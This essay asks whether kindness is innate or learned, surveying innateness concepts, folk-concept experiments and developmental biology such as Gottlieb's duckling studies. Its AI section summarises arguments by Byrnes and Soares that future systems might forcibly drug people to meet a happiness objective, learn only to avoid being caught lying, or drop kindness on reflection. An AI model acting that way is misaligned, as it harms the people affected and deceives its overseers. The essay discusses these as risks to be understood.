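# Is kindness innate or learned? Why the question may be ill-posed, and what could replace it

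## What is being asked when we ask whether kindness is innate

Kindness is helping others out of concern for their welfare. People have long disagreed about where it comes from. Some hold that it belongs to human nature, so children would show a good deal of it under almost any upbringing. Others hold that children get it from parents, companions and the culture around them. In everyday speech, "innate" describes a characteristic that an organism has by nature, without acquiring it from experience, and the usual opposites are "learned" and "acquired". The contrast is ancient, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* (2009), and it later became central to the dispute between rationalist and empiricist philosophers. More recently it has entered arguments about artificial intelligence (AI), because some people who try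 to forecast how AI systems will treat people reason from the origin of human kindness.

### Four parts of kindness

The word "kindness" covers at least four things: helping behaviour, the motive behind it, the range of people or animals a person helps, and the judgement that one ought to help. These often occur together, but they don't have to.

Suppose an old woman's shopping bag splits on the stairs of a block of flats and her oranges roll away. One neighbour picks them up because he is behind with the rent and the landlord is standing in the hall. He helps, but not out of concern for her. The woman next door hears what has happened and is sorry that her broken leg keeps her from helping, so she has the motive without the behaviour. A man from the ground floor helps because he cares about the old woman, but he would not have helped the family upstairs, whom he regards as foreigners. His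 concern extends to few people, and he has never thought that he ought to help. The tenant across the landing believes that neighbours ought to help each other and has told his children so, but he doesn't much care about this neighbour, and he shuts his door.

By the definition above, only the man from the ground floor did something kind, since only he both helped and cared. But range and judgement account for much of what people hope for in a kind person. They want that person to be good to strangers as well as friends, and to help even on days when the feeling is weak. Range matters especially in discussions of AI, where the hope is that a very capable system would care about people who are weaker than it is and have nothing it needs.

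Each of these parts could develop separately. A person might care about others' distress from very early in life and only later, through schooling or travel, come to care about the distress of foreigners. Someone who asks whether kindness is innate may therefore be asking any of four questions, and evidence that bears on one may not help answer the others.

### Genes, traits and learning

A trait is any observable characteristic of an organism, such as blood group, height, fear of dogs or readiness to share food. DNA is the molecule that parents pass on to their offspring, and a gene is a stretch of it that cells use as a template for making a protein or some other working molecule. Genes come in variants, and an organism's genotype is the set of variants it carries. The environment is everything else that affects how the organism develops, including the womb, food, temperature, disease and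 the behavior of other people.

Learning is a psychological process that extracts information from experience, so it is narrower than the influence of the environment. A child who comes to speak Portuguese by growing up hearing it has learned the language. A child who begins to share after noticing that her brother gets thanked for sharing has also learned to do so.

A trait can depend on the environment without being learned. A child who goes hungry for years will usually end up shorter than he would have been with enough to eat, but nobody learns to be tall. Food supplies energy and material for growth, not information about height that the child takes in and applies. Similarly, the skin of the palm thickens where a tool rubs it, but no one would say the callus was learned.

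The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a harder case, the water flea *Daphnia pulex*, which grows defensive armour only if it detects chemical traces of predators while it is developing. The chemical carries information in the sense that it is associated with a danger that the armour suits. But the response is the growth of a body part, and it involves nothing like perception, inference or conditioning (forming associations through repeated experience). By the definition used here, the armour is not learned, although it comes closer to being learned than height does.

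Character traits, too, can be neither learned nor what most people would call innate. Phineas Gage, a nineteenth-century railway worker, survived an accident in which an iron rod passed through the front of his brain, and he reportedly developed several new personality traits. Whether or not those reports are accurate, such an injury could in principle make a considerate person callous. The environment would have caused the change, though no one would have taught the person to be callous. So showing that a trait is unlearned doesn't establish that it is innate in the everyday sense, nor does showing that the environment affects kindness establish that anyone learns it.

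### Why people ask about AI

Most of the AI assistants now in use are language models, programs that produce text. *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), by Marks, Lindsey and Olah of the AI company Anthropic, describes how developers make them. In pretraining, the first stage, the model practises predicting what comes next in a very large collection of documents, such as books, news articles, computer code and web forum conversations. In post-training, the developer gives it dialogues between a user and an assistant and adjusts it so that the assistant's replies become more helpful, more accurate and less often harmful.

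Reinforcement learning is a different way of training, and developers also use it within post-training. The program tries actions, a rule called the reward function scores the results, and the actions that led to high scores become more likely.

None of these systems has had a childhood or descends from social animals. Anyone who wants to know whether one of them would care about people has little evidence except the human case, and so asks what made humans kind. This question has led to two arguments that tend toward opposite conclusions.

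### The argument from evolved drives

1. Human kindness rests on drives that evolution built into human beings.
2. AI systems lack those drives.
3. So AI systems will not be kind by default.

Here, a drive is a lasting tendency to find some things rewarding and others, such as the sound of someone crying, distressing. "By default" means unless someone finds a way to change that.

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that most humans are not ruthless because evolution gave them social instincts. "ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence, a system far more capable than any person. Byrnes is mainly concerned with future systems that would combine reinforcement learning with planning, and so would search for whatever actions best achieve their objective. If the objective is for a certain person to be happy, forcibly drugging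 that person is a possible plan. If the system is penalised for lying, it may learn only to avoid getting caught. Humans also plan and respond to reward, but Byrnes thinks their social instincts keep most of them from being ruthless. Programmers might supply a substitute for those instincts, but in Byrnes's view nobody yet knows how.

The argument has a gap between its second and third lines, because something other than the human drives might produce kindness in a machine. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, tries to rule this out in the essay "Niceness is unnatural".

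Soares is answering people who hope that training will itself tend to produce kindness. They think a young mind that grows up among other agents, gaining when it treats them well and losing when it treats them badly, may commonly come to care about them for their own sake. They can point out that sociopaths have not displaced everyone else in the human population. They can also point out that people are rather good at detecting cheats and partners who want a deal but do not care about them, and that such partners do worse as a result. Soares does not dispute these facts, but he gives four reasons for thinking that they offer little hope about AI.

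The benefits that kindness brought our ancestors could have come in other ways. Kind people left more children than unkind ones, presumably because others trusted them and formed alliances with them. One way to gain such trust and allies is to adopt some of another's aims as one's own. Others are to have a reputation for honesty, to have a mind whose workings a partner can inspect, or to merge with the partner altogether. The last two might be easier for software than for people.

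Human kindness also has many details that could have turned out differently, such as how far people adopt one another's aims, how long their patience lasts, which kinds of cheating offend them, and what separates tolerance from friendship. These details depended on the conditions our ancestors lived in and the kind of brain they had. Soares argues that a very different mind would probably fill them in differently, and that a human might not recognise the result as kindness at all. He notes that power corrupts people, and suggests that an AI might have a similar weakness with an unfamiliar trigger that nobody had thought to guard against.

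Soares's third reason concerns empathy. He finds it plausible that people understand others with the same mental machinery they use to understand themselves, which would explain why imagining someone else's pain can hurt. An AI may have no single thing that functions as pain, and its model of a human being need not resemble its model of itself, so the training that makes a human sympathetic might affect an AI quite differently. Soares offers this as one illustration of how much can depend on the way a mind works, and he does not claim that AI systems will certainly lack empathy.

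Even a system that had picked up some kindness might not keep it. Soares expects an advanced AI to notice and resolve conflicts among its own aims, and the result could depend heavily on how it does so. Suppose its concern for people operates only when a smiling face is in front of its camera. On noticing this, it might extend the concern to people it cannot see, or it might drop the concern as an inconsistency. Soares compares this to a person who greatly enjoys sneering at rivals but gives it up after thinking over a much weaker doubt about it.

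This last reason does not depend on kindness being innate. A system that had learned kindness from people, as a child might, could also reason its way out of being kind. So Soares's case is broader than the three numbered lines, and someone who rejected the first line would still have to answer part of it.

### The argument from human text

1. People learn kindness from other people and from their culture.
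2. AI systems learn from text that people have written.
3. So AI systems can acquire kindness.

One theory people bring to the first premise is shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a short summary from the research centre where Turner then worked, gives the example of seeing a friend smile. The smile activates the brain's reward centre, and the brain then strengthens the thoughts that led up to that moment, such as the decision to meet or to tell a joke. With repetition, the person develops a "shard", a lasting influence on their choices in situations that involve friendship. On this account, a person's values form from rewarded experience within their lifetime.

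Marks and colleagues give the most developed account of the second premise. They argue that a model has to represent the people in human writing to predict it well. They show a model without post-training continuing a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David for a reference, unaware that he wants the same job. The model has David protect his own ambitions and write a lukewarm one. To do this, it had to keep track of what each of them wanted and knew. Marks and colleagues call such characters "personas", and they think that post-training mostly selects and refines one of them, the assistant, without changing its nature. Anthropic even writes in its summary of the work, *The persona selection model* (2026), that human-like behaviour "appears to be the default".

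As David's reference shows, being human-like is not the same as being kind. Text contains many characters, including cruel ones, which is one reason the conclusion uses "can" where the other argument uses "will not". Both conclusions could be true, because a system might not be kind by default but still be able to learn kindness if its developers taught it properly.

The two camps agree on some points. Byrnes grants that a system which gets its abilities by imitating humans is not ruthless by default, because the humans it imitates are not, and he counts present language models among such systems. He disagrees with the optimists about future systems because he believes that no system can become superintelligent by imitation alone. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky concede less. In *If AIs are trained on human data, doesn't that make them likelier ...*, part of the online supplement to their book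 *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say that a system that has learned from human writing is more likely to care about the things people have words for, such as love and friendship, but that this "doesn't help much". They argue that a model may need a concept of kindness to predict the next word, yet not guide its own conduct by that concept in the way people mean it. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is, and Anthropic adds that longer and more intensive post-training may make future systems less like the characters in human writing.

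Each argument classifies human kindness as innate or learned and bases a forecast about machines on that classification. Some of the material used to support these arguments does not fit that division well. Pope and Turner hold that friendship is a learned value, but they also suppose that genes supply the crude reward circuitry from which such learning starts. The constitution that Anthropic has written for its model Claude describes people as developing their characters "via their nature and their environment and experiences", which covers both categories. The word "innate" also has several senses, and kindness has the four parts that the neighbours on the stairs display between them. If some of those parts are innate and others learned, or if the two categories are badly defined, then the opening premise of each argument needs restating before anyone can say whether it is true.

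## The different things "innate" can mean

The different senses of "innate" have caused confusion in psychology for more than a century. In 1919 the psychologist Knight Dunlap complained about a writer who had grouped various kinds of fighting as a "pugnacious instinct" and then inferred from the instinct that there would always be wars. Dunlap accepted the grouping as long as everyone understood it as a convenience, like the arrangement of papers in a filing system. But grouping behaviours gives no reason to think that people will go on showing them whatever their circumstances.

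The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy follows this complaint from Dunlap to the biologist Patrick Bateson, who in 1991 found at least six meanings in use. A scientist who called a piece of behaviour innate might mean any of the following:

- It is present at birth.
- Individuals differ in it because their genes differ.
- It became adapted over the course of evolution.
- It does not change as the animal develops.
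- All members of the species share it.
- The animal did not learn it.

Bateson thought the ambiguity led researchers into bad inferences. His work on imprinting, the process by which many young birds learn to recognise their parents, showed that behaviour which appears early in life can depend heavily on particular features of the environment. Someone who hears that a trait is present at birth and concludes that upbringing makes no difference to it may be wrong.

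The same mistake is easy to make about kindness. Suppose a psychologist finds that nearly all children in a large study try to comfort a crying playmate by the age of two. A journalist writes that comforting is innate. A nursery manager reads the article and decides that harsh discipline can do no damage, since the children will turn out kind anyway. But the psychologist measured only when comforting appears and how many children do it, not how harsh treatment affects it.

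### Twenty-six definitions

In *Innateness and the sciences* (2006), Bateson and the philosopher Matteo Mameli later examined 26 ways of turning the everyday idea of innateness into a scientific definition. They asked whether scientists could use each definition, and whether it picked out roughly the traits that people ordinarily call innate. To judge ordinary usage, they relied on dictionaries and on intuitions that seemed to them widespread, not on a survey.

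All 26 definitions had problems. Some fit no trait at all. If an innate trait is one that the organism never acquired, only the contents of the fertilised egg qualify, because everything else comes later. Other definitions are too broad. If a trait is innate when it is insensitive to something in the environment, every trait qualifies. For example, as far as anyone knows, a baby's limbs grow the same way however much television its mother watched during pregnancy.

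Several of Bateson's six meanings also have problems. "Present at birth" excludes sexual and parental behaviour, much of which people call innate although it appears only in adults, and it includes whatever the young learn before birth. "Not learned" depends on the definition of learning, which scientists disagree about, and it makes sense only for minds. Mameli and Bateson rejected high heritability as a meaning because heritability is a statistic about differences within a population, so an animal's trait could become more or less innate when other animals joined or left the population.

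Eight definitions remained. On these, a trait might count as innate for any of the following reasons:

- It appears reliably at a particular stage of life, as some behaviour does at sexual maturity.
- Only conditions foreign to the species' evolutionary past could have produced a different trait in its place. Ordinary human limbs meet this test, because it takes something like the drug thalidomide in the womb to change them.
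- It does not come from a mechanism that evolved to produce different traits in different surroundings, and no foreign condition of that kind has affected it. This shuts out whatever an animal learns, since learning is one such mechanism, and it also shuts out the effects of thalidomide.
- Many other useful traits depend on it, so that a change in it would upset them too. The technical name is generative entrenchment.
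- An evolved mechanism protects its development against certain disturbances in the environment. Biologists call this buffering canalization.
- An evolved mechanism keeps the trait as it is once it has developed.
- Nearly all normal members of the species have it.
- It is an adaptation with a genetic basis, which means that it spread because ancestors whose genes disposed them to it left more offspring.

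Each of these is an innateness property, meaning a property that people use the word "innate" to refer to. Mameli and Bateson thought all eight were scientifically useful, but found no principled way to choose one as the true meaning. A bigger difficulty was that a trait can have some of the eight properties and lack others.

### Traits that have one property and lack another

Ospreys catch live fish with their talons. This behavior is typical of the species, but each bird masters it only through long practice. Mameli and Bateson describe how natural selection could still have produced it. Suppose a mutation made some ospreys able or eager to learn to fish, and these birds left more young than the others. The mutation would spread, and fishing with it. Fishing would then be an adaptation with a genetic basis, even though every osprey would still have to learn it.

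A trait can also be an adaptation without being typical of its species. In some turtle species, the temperature of the eggs determines the sex of the young, with females developing above about 30°C and males below. Being female is an adaptation in these turtles, but it isn't typical of the species, because males are just as normal. Reliable appearance doesn't guarantee later stability either. The human smile appears in the fifth or sixth week of life, and social life and culture then change it a great deal. Food preferences often follow the opposite pattern, since experience shapes them easily at first but changes them only with difficulty once they are established.

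The critics' argument can now be put in three lines:

1. People use "innate" for several different properties.
2. A trait can have one of these properties and lack another.
3. So evidence that a trait has one of them does not establish that it has another.

This conclusion is modest. If two of the properties occurred together in 95 out of 100 traits, finding one would still be good reason to expect the other, despite exceptions like the ospreys and the turtles. Mameli and Bateson accept this. They scored nine traits against their eight properties and found that grooming in rats had all eight, the belief that the Earth is round had none, and most of the rest had only some. But they chose those nine traits to show that the properties can separate, and they acknowledge that nobody has systematic evidence of how often this happens.

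To find out, they suggest counting how many of the innateness properties each of a large number of traits has, and graphing how many traits get each score. If most traits had either nearly all the properties or hardly any, the graph would have two humps, and "innate" would be a reasonable name for the traits in the high-scoring hump. If the scores were spread evenly, there would be no such group to name. The result might differ between fields, with two humps for insect behaviour, say, and a flat line for human thought.

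Without such a count, arguments from evolution are especially open to criticism. Mameli and Bateson criticise evolutionary psychologists for reasoning that if a mental trait helped people survive and reproduce in the Pleistocene, when much of human evolution took place, it now develops in all normal human beings. Selection can favour a trait whose development depends on conditions that were always present at the time. Perhaps concern for others develops only in children who spend their days among a dozen relatives of all ages. It could then be an adaptation and still fail to develop in a child who grows up in a flat with one exhausted parent.

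The osprey example also applies to the two arguments about AI. One starts from the premise that human kindness rests on evolved drives, the other from the premise that people learn it. Both premises could be true, because evolution may have given children drives that make them ready to learn kindness, much as it gave young ospreys whatever makes them learn to fish. Showing that kindness is an adaptation therefore does not refute the claim that each child learns it.

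### Twenty questions about kindness

Each of the four parts of kindness could have or lack each innateness property. The table below covers five of these properties. Mameli and Bateson dropped "not learned", but the table includes it because their objections matter less once "learning" has a fixed meaning and the trait is psychological. "Evidence" marks questions that observation could answer as they stand, and "Definition first" marks those that have no answer until someone decides what counts.

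| | Helping behaviour | Motive | Range | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appears reliably at a certain age | Evidence: when do children begin to help? | Evidence: when do they begin to care how someone else feels? | Evidence: when do they begin to favour some people over others? | Definition first: does a child's protest count, or must the child state a rule? |
| Typical of the species | Evidence: do people help one another in every society? | Evidence: does nearly everyone care about somebody? | Evidence: do people everywhere draw the limits in the same place? | Evidence: do adults in every society think they ought to help? |
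| Adaptation with a genetic basis | Evidence: did helpers leave more offspring because they helped? | Evidence: did selection favour concern, or only the help? | Evidence: did selection favour helping kin, partners or strangers? | Evidence: did selection favour this judgement, or is it a by-product of general reasoning? |
| Canalized | Evidence: do neglected children come to help? | Evidence: do neglected children come to care? | Evidence: does concern for outsiders survive an upbringing among people who hate them? | Evidence: do children whom adults treat unjustly come to think that one ought to help? |
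| Not learned | Evidence: do children help without reward or example? | Evidence: do they care without having learned to? | Evidence: do children pick up from others whom to leave out? | Definition first: can there be a judgement without words, which a child has to learn? |

Eighteen of the twenty cells contain questions of evidence, some harder than others. A researcher can watch a child help, but has to infer whether the child cares or just wants company. The questions about adaptation are hard to test because they concern people who died long ago. The other two cells, both about the judgement in young children, need a definition first. Researchers can ask an adult what she thinks she ought to do, but with a child of eighteen months they have to decide whether an angry shout at a greedy puppet counts as a judgement about what the puppet ought to have done.

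An answer in one cell may be weak evidence about the next. Showing that helping is an adaptation, for example, wouldn't show that concern for others is one, because a person who helps in order to be helped in return may do as much good as one who cares. Mameli and Bateson quote Daniel Lehrman, a psychologist who studied animal behaviour, as saying that "nature selects for outcomes". Selection can favour an outcome whatever the motive behind it, and whether or not the animal has to learn it.

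### What people mean by "innate"

The critics also make a psychological claim, that people slide from one property to another, and philosophers have tested parts of it with questionnaires. *The Concept of Innateness as an Object of Empirical Enquiry* (Samuels, 2016) reviews this research, some of which is Samuels's own. The research starts from the finding that people tend to think each kind of living thing has a hidden inner nature that makes it what it is. For example, adults asked to imagine a cow raised by pigs routinely expect it to moo.

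Griffiths, Machery and Linquist (2008), in *The Vernacular Concept of Innateness*, proposed that people call a trait innate when they think it comes from this inner nature, and that they look for three signs of it: fixity (the environment does not affect whether the trait develops), typicality (all normal members of the species have it) and function (it benefits the animal). To test this, they gave people without training in biology short accounts of how various birds acquire their song. Each account had a sentence on whether an adult male's song depends on the songs he heard when young, another on whether all males of the species sing the same song, and a third on whether the song attracts mates and defends territory or has no real function. Readers then rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that, for instance, the song of the male alder flycatcher is innate.

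Fixity raised the ratings most. Typicality also raised them, independently of fixity, so a song with only one of these signs was still rated higher than a song with neither. Function had little effect, and in two of the three experiments the effect was not significant. In 2011 the same researchers, with Karola Stotz, asked people whether an animal's trait was "in its DNA" instead of whether it was innate. Function then predicted the answers better than typicality did, and the three signs together accounted for 46 per cent of the variation in the answers, compared with 16 per cent when the question used "innate". The researchers took both wordings to express the same everyday idea. Samuels suspects that "DNA" also makes people think of natural selection, and so of usefulness.

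Samuels does not think these results prove the critics' charge. Sliding from one property to another takes two steps. A person hears that a trait is typical and concludes that it is innate, and then concludes from this that, say, no upbringing could change it. The birdsong studies tested only the first step. There is nothing wrong with applying a concept on several independent grounds, as geologists do when they judge whether a substance is a mineral. To test the second step, someone would have to tell people only that a trait is innate and see what else they conclude about it. For this step the critics rely on published passages in which, they say, psychologists and biologists draw unjustified inferences of this kind.

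In one of several 2013 studies by Samuels and Josh Knobe, 60 Yale students read that young flycatchers need about four hours of sunlight before they can navigate by the sun. Half read that the birds use this time to learn how the sun's position relates to the time of day, and the other half read that the light activates a region of the brain. The two groups did not differ significantly in how innate they thought the ability was (4.7 against 5.1), although cognitive scientists take it as obvious that nothing learned is innate.

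Another story was about a baby with a rare genetic condition. If it drank its mother's milk in its first two weeks, it would grow up with extraordinary mathematical ability or, in the other version, a serious mental disability. An expensive formula would make it develop normally, but the parents chose milk. Readers rated the innateness of the ability at 4.7 and that of the disability at 3.3. They may have believed that abilities are more often innate than disabilities, so Knobe and Samuels wrote a story about an unspecified "Trait X". Because of the way people's genes work, nearly everyone develops it as long as their parents sometimes treat them decently or, in the other version, badly. Twenty students in a university dining hall rated the trait 4.6 in the version with decent treatment and 2.7 in the other.

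Knobe and Samuels then put all three stories online. Of the 6,549 people who finished the questionnaire, 1,506 said they worked in research, including 350 psychologists, 435 biologists and 158 linguists. Some participants saw one version of each story. Others saw both, with the differing words underlined, and had to explain whether the difference mattered.

| Versions compared | Average ratings when each person saw one version | Average ratings when each person saw both |
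|---|---|---|
| Milk causes ability / disability | 4.56 / 3.90 | 4.62 / 4.33 |
| Decent / bad treatment causes Trait X | 4.10 / 3.48 | 3.92 / 3.79 |
| Birds' brains activated / birds learn | 4.75 / 4.61 | 5.3 / 4.2 |

Researchers and non-researchers answered in much the same way. Samuels concludes that scientists share everyone else's concept of innateness and have no separate technical one. Scientists and people without scientific training both correct their answers when they notice that they have overlooked learning or let their moral views affect their judgment.

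None of these stories was about kindness, but the one about Trait X resembles a common view of it, that nearly every child will come to care about others as long as adults treat it decently. In a matching story about spite, nearly every child would become spiteful because adults sometimes treat it badly. Genes and upbringing would play the same part in both stories. Yet if the results carry over, readers would be more willing to call the kindness innate than the spite. Kindness may therefore seem innate partly because people approve of kind treatment and of what it produces.

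The effect is probably small. The gap was nearly two points among twenty students but about 0.6 among thousands of people online, while individual answers typically lay more than two points from the average. Asking the same question about spite at the same time is a simple precaution, since the gap nearly vanished when people saw both versions.

The studies have other limits. The early samples were small groups of students at one American university, and all the studies concern an English word. The online sample was large, but dividing it by field leaves much smaller groups. *Scientists' Concepts of Innateness* (2019), by Edouard Machery and colleagues, reanalysed Knobe and Samuels's data in this way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it found no significant difference between the answers of psychologists, linguists and biologists, although biologists rated the concept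 as less important to their own field. Machery and colleagues take this as support for the idea that scientists keep returning to the everyday concept, whatever their training. But the 158 linguists were divided among different versions of a story, so at most a few dozen read each one, and a study could easily miss a real difference with groups of that size.

### Whether the properties go together

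How useful the everyday concept is to scientists depends largely on whether the properties it combines usually occur together. Khalidi (2015), in *Innateness as a natural cognitive kind*, argues that they do, at least in the study of the mind, though he allows that the word may have outlived its usefulness in much of biology. Critics had compared "innate" to "jade", a name that turned out to cover two chemically different minerals that look alike. Khalidi tries to meet their challenge to explain why the properties occur together.

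In Khalidi's sense, a capacity is triggered when the experience that sets it off contains much less information than the capacity itself. A child who can acquire a capacity from so little need not learn it by observation or practice, so it is more likely to appear early. It will also appear in many different environments, because nearly all of them supply the little that it needs. Khalidi cites an experiment in which chicks raised in circular, rectangular or C-shaped cages were equally good at using the geometry of a space to find their bearings. Evolution can produce this kind of constancy through canalization. Khalidi admits that these features don't always occur together, but neither do the symptoms of many diseases, and doctors still find it useful to name the disease.

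This is a reasonable answer for the capacities he has in mind, which represent things such as space, number and other agents, but it is less convincing for kindness. Two of the nine properties on his list isolate an innate capacity from the rest of the mind. It works independently of what a person otherwise believes, and other capacities can't easily modify it. But concern for other people can depend on what a person believes about them. A woman may feel sorry for a man begging outside the station and stop feeling sorry when she hears that he robbed her sister.

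Early appearance is also weaker evidence here that a trait is unlearned. A two-year-old has had two years of people feeding her, carrying her and comforting her when she cried. Mameli and Bateson point out that even a very young animal may have had useful experience. They give the example of mallard ducklings, which recognise their species' call better after hatching if they have heard their own calls inside the egg.

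Khalidi's tentative list of nine properties does not include being an adaptation. So even if the nine do go together, that doesn't support the argument that kindness must develop under almost any upbringing because it evolved by natural selection. The philosopher Nicholas Shea concludes from recent work in evolutionary and developmental biology that the innateness properties do not cluster. Nobody seems to have made the count that Mameli and Bateson proposed, for kindness or anything else.

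Another reply is that the concept is confused but needn't be given up. Samuels credits this reply to the philosopher Fiona Cowie, who argued in 2009 that a problematic concept can still be useful. "Gene", "species" and "element" are plausible examples, since scientists have made discoveries with all of them while disagreeing about what they mean. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Innateness and Contemporary Theories of Cognition* goes further and treats the concept as sound because cognitive scientists keep using it. But they would also keep using it if it were a confused everyday idea they found hard to drop, as Machery and colleagues believe, so their continued use of it doesn't favour either side.

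Cowie's reply is stronger, and the online study suggests how it could work in practice. People who saw both versions of a story relied less on their moral views and paid more attention to learning. A research group that compares cases this way, and says which property it is testing, can probably use the word "innate" without much harm. But most people who hear that kindness is innate have only that one claim, and have to guess whether the speaker means that toddlers show it, that evolution favoured it, or that a bad childhood won't destroy it.

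## The argument from development

Specifying which property "innate" refers to answers the complaint about ambiguity, but some critics would still object that the contrast between innate and acquired traits misdescribes how organisms grow. They argue that genes and environment act together at every stage of development, and that neither produces a trait by itself. This objection took its modern form in the 1950s, in a dispute about what scientists can learn by raising animals in isolation.

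### Lorenz and the deprivation experiment

The Austrian zoologist Konrad Lorenz and his Dutch colleague Niko Tinbergen founded ethology, a Darwinian approach to animal behaviour. They treated a pattern of behaviour, such as a bird's courtship display, as an evolved feature of the species, and they compared displays across related species as an anatomist compares skeletons. To do this, they needed to distinguish behaviour that belonged to the species from behaviour that an individual had learned.

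Johnston (1988), in *Developmental explanation and the ontogeny of birdsong*, describes how Lorenz distinguished learned from innate behaviour in the 1930s. Lorenz held that learned behaviour depended on the animal's experience and innate behaviour on its genes. Every piece of behaviour was either learned or innate, never both, provided the observer had divided behaviour into the right units. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four marks by which the early ethologists recognised innate behaviour: it has a constant form, is typical of the species, develops in animals raised in isolation, and appears fully formed in animals that have had no chance to practise it.

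A deprivation experiment tests for the last two marks. A researcher raises a songbird from the egg without letting it hear another member of its species, then listens to what it sings the following spring. The song counts as innate if the bird sings it normally and as learned if it doesn't. Biologists went on using this experiment for decades. Johnston cites a 1984 study in which Donald Kroodsma raised alder and willow flycatchers in isolation, heard no difference between their songs and those of wild birds, and concluded that the songs were innate.

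In 1953 the American psychologist Daniel Lehrman published a critique of Lorenz's theory, partly about what the experiment can show. A bird that has never heard an adult sing has still had food, warmth, light and the sound of its own voice. If it sings normally, the researcher learns that it didn't need to hear adults, but not whether it needed the other things, because the researcher didn't remove them. Lehrman objected to the step from "this factor is not needed" to "the trait is innate", a claim that doesn't specify any factor.

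Tinbergen came to agree. By 1963 he held that the experimenter could correctly conclude only that a particular feature of the environment had no influence. He also called the use of "innate" for behaviour "heuristically harmful", meaning bad for research.

The opposite result is hard to interpret too. *Origins of Knowledge*, a review of research on young animals, reports that rodents raised in darkness do not develop a normal visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes sight. Suppose a rat raised this way fails to recognise a shape. Recognising the shape is then learned, by Lorenz's rule. But the rat may have failed because its visual cortex developed abnormally, in which case the experiment provides little evidence about learning.

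Lehrman's other objection was that attributing a behaviour to genes leaves its development unexplained. Genes do not contain a song or a courtship display, so researchers still have to find out how the animal develops one. Lehrman thought that behaviour emerges from the whole organism in a given setting, and that the organism at any moment is already the product of many earlier interactions. Johnston points out that later writers often misread him as speaking of an interaction between genes and environment. Lorenz eventually gave up the claim that whole traits are innate, and in 1965 he applied the word to the information behind them instead.

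### Gottlieb's ducklings

Lehrman's point about deprivation experiments is important partly because the experiences that researchers leave in place can affect development. The psychologist Gilbert Gottlieb spent much of his career demonstrating such effects.

After mallard ducklings hatch, their mother leads them from the nest with an assembly call, and they need to follow her rather than another bird. *Experiential Canalization of Behavioral Development* (Gottlieb, 1991) describes experiments by Gottlieb and others, who hatched mallards and wood ducks in incubators so that the young had never heard a mother. They then played both species' maternal calls to each duckling at the same time, and the ducklings went to the call of their own species. Mallards respond to the rate of the notes, about four a second, and wood ducks to a fall in pitch at around 1,200 hertz. By Lorenz's rule, the preference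 was innate.

A duck embryo begins to call before it hatches, and it can hear itself and the embryos in neighbouring eggs. These calls sound nothing like the hen's to a human ear, but they share some of the features by which ducklings recognise her. Gottlieb prevented mallard embryos from making any sound and kept them from hearing their siblings. After hatching, these ducklings responded as strongly to the maternal calls of other species as to the mallard hen's.

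Gottlieb reports that the silenced ducklings still responded to the mallard call but no longer singled it out from other species' calls that resembled it in the relevant features. Retellings sometimes overstate this result. *Developmental and dynamic systems*, an article on sex and gender research, describes the preference as "eliminated".

Gottlieb then tried to find out what the embryos had to hear by comparing embryos exposed to recordings of the embryonic call at different speeds (*Development of species identification in ducklings*, 1982). The hen's call runs at about 3.7 notes a second.

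| What the embryos heard | Did they prefer the hen's call at its normal rate? |
|---|---|
| The call at a steady 2.1 notes a second | No, exposure had no more effect than silence |
| The call at a steady 5.8 notes a second | No, exposure had no more effect than silence |
| The call at a steady 4 notes a second, with a test 24 hours later | No |
| The call at a steady 4 notes a second, with a test 48 hours later | Yes |
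| The call at all three rates, with a test 24 hours after hatching | Yes |

The two-day delay puzzled Gottlieb. He suspected that his recordings had caused it, since a real embryo varies the rate of its call. In the last comparison, he played the call at varying rates, as embryos normally hear it, and the ducklings no longer needed the extra day. In a further experiment, he found that for normal perception the embryos had to hear the rise and fall of the call's pitch as well as its rhythm.

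Gottlieb found in 1982 that playing the call after hatching worked as well as playing it before, but in 1991 he wrote that the experience is ineffective after hatching. Part of the explanation may be that the ducklings' own calls lose the necessary features when they hatch, so in nature only an embryo hears those features. But this doesn't explain why a recording of the right call worked after hatching in one account and not in the other.

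Either way, an earlier experience helped ducklings recognise their mother even though they had never met her. Researchers had overlooked this experience because nobody had to provide it. An embryo that can call hears its own voice, whether it is in an incubator or a nest.

Hearing these calls also protects a duckling against the wrong attachment. In work published in 1987, Gottlieb played silenced mallard ducklings the maternal call of either a chicken or a wood duck, and they came to prefer the one they heard. He first tested them with only those two calls because he didn't believe either could compete with a mallard's. When he later included the mallard call, silenced ducklings could still become attached to the other species. Ducklings that had heard the embryonic call resisted such training. Gottlieb called this canalization by experience. An ordinary experience had helped buffer normal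 development against disturbance, a role biologists had usually credited to genes.

According to Gottlieb, experience can maintain something that has already developed, affect when something develops, or bring about something that would not have developed without it. Some of these experiences are very hard to guess. In one study he cites, Josh Wallman prevented newly hatched chicks from seeing their own toes for two days. Chicks normally peck at mealworms and eat them, but these chicks only stared at them.

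People who believe in innate knowledge can accept all of this. The review *Origins of Knowledge* cites Gottlieb for the view that the duck's hearing is already tuned so that the little an embryo hears is enough to direct it to its own species later. That is a fair reading, since hearing embryonic calls leads a duckling to prefer the hen's call, even though the two are not closely alike. The preference also has several of the properties that lead people to call a trait innate. Nearly all mallards have it, it appears early, and it doesn't depend on hearing the mother. Gottlieb's results refute the narrower claim that the preference develops without any relevant experience.

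### Developmental systems theory

The philosopher Paul Griffiths, who studied how people judge the innateness of birdsong, and the psychologist Russell Gray drew a more general conclusion from work like this. In *The Developmental Systems Perspective*, they define a developmental system as all the resources that interact to rebuild an organism's life cycle in each generation. They object to treating genes as the only part of this system that an organism inherits.

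Griffiths and Gray apply the word "inheritance" to any resource that is reliably present from one generation to the next and helps to explain why offspring resemble their parents. A mammal gets from its mother an egg cell with membranes and chemical gradients, and then a womb that feeds and stimulates it. Aphids pass on bacteria that let them live on plants too poor to nourish them otherwise, and an aphid that loses its bacteria to antibiotics is stunted and sterile. Many eucalyptus seeds cannot germinate until a bushfire has scorched them, and the trees make such fires more likely by dropping resinous litter and growing long ribbons of bark that carry burning material to new ground. A hermit crab needs shells that other animals have discarded.

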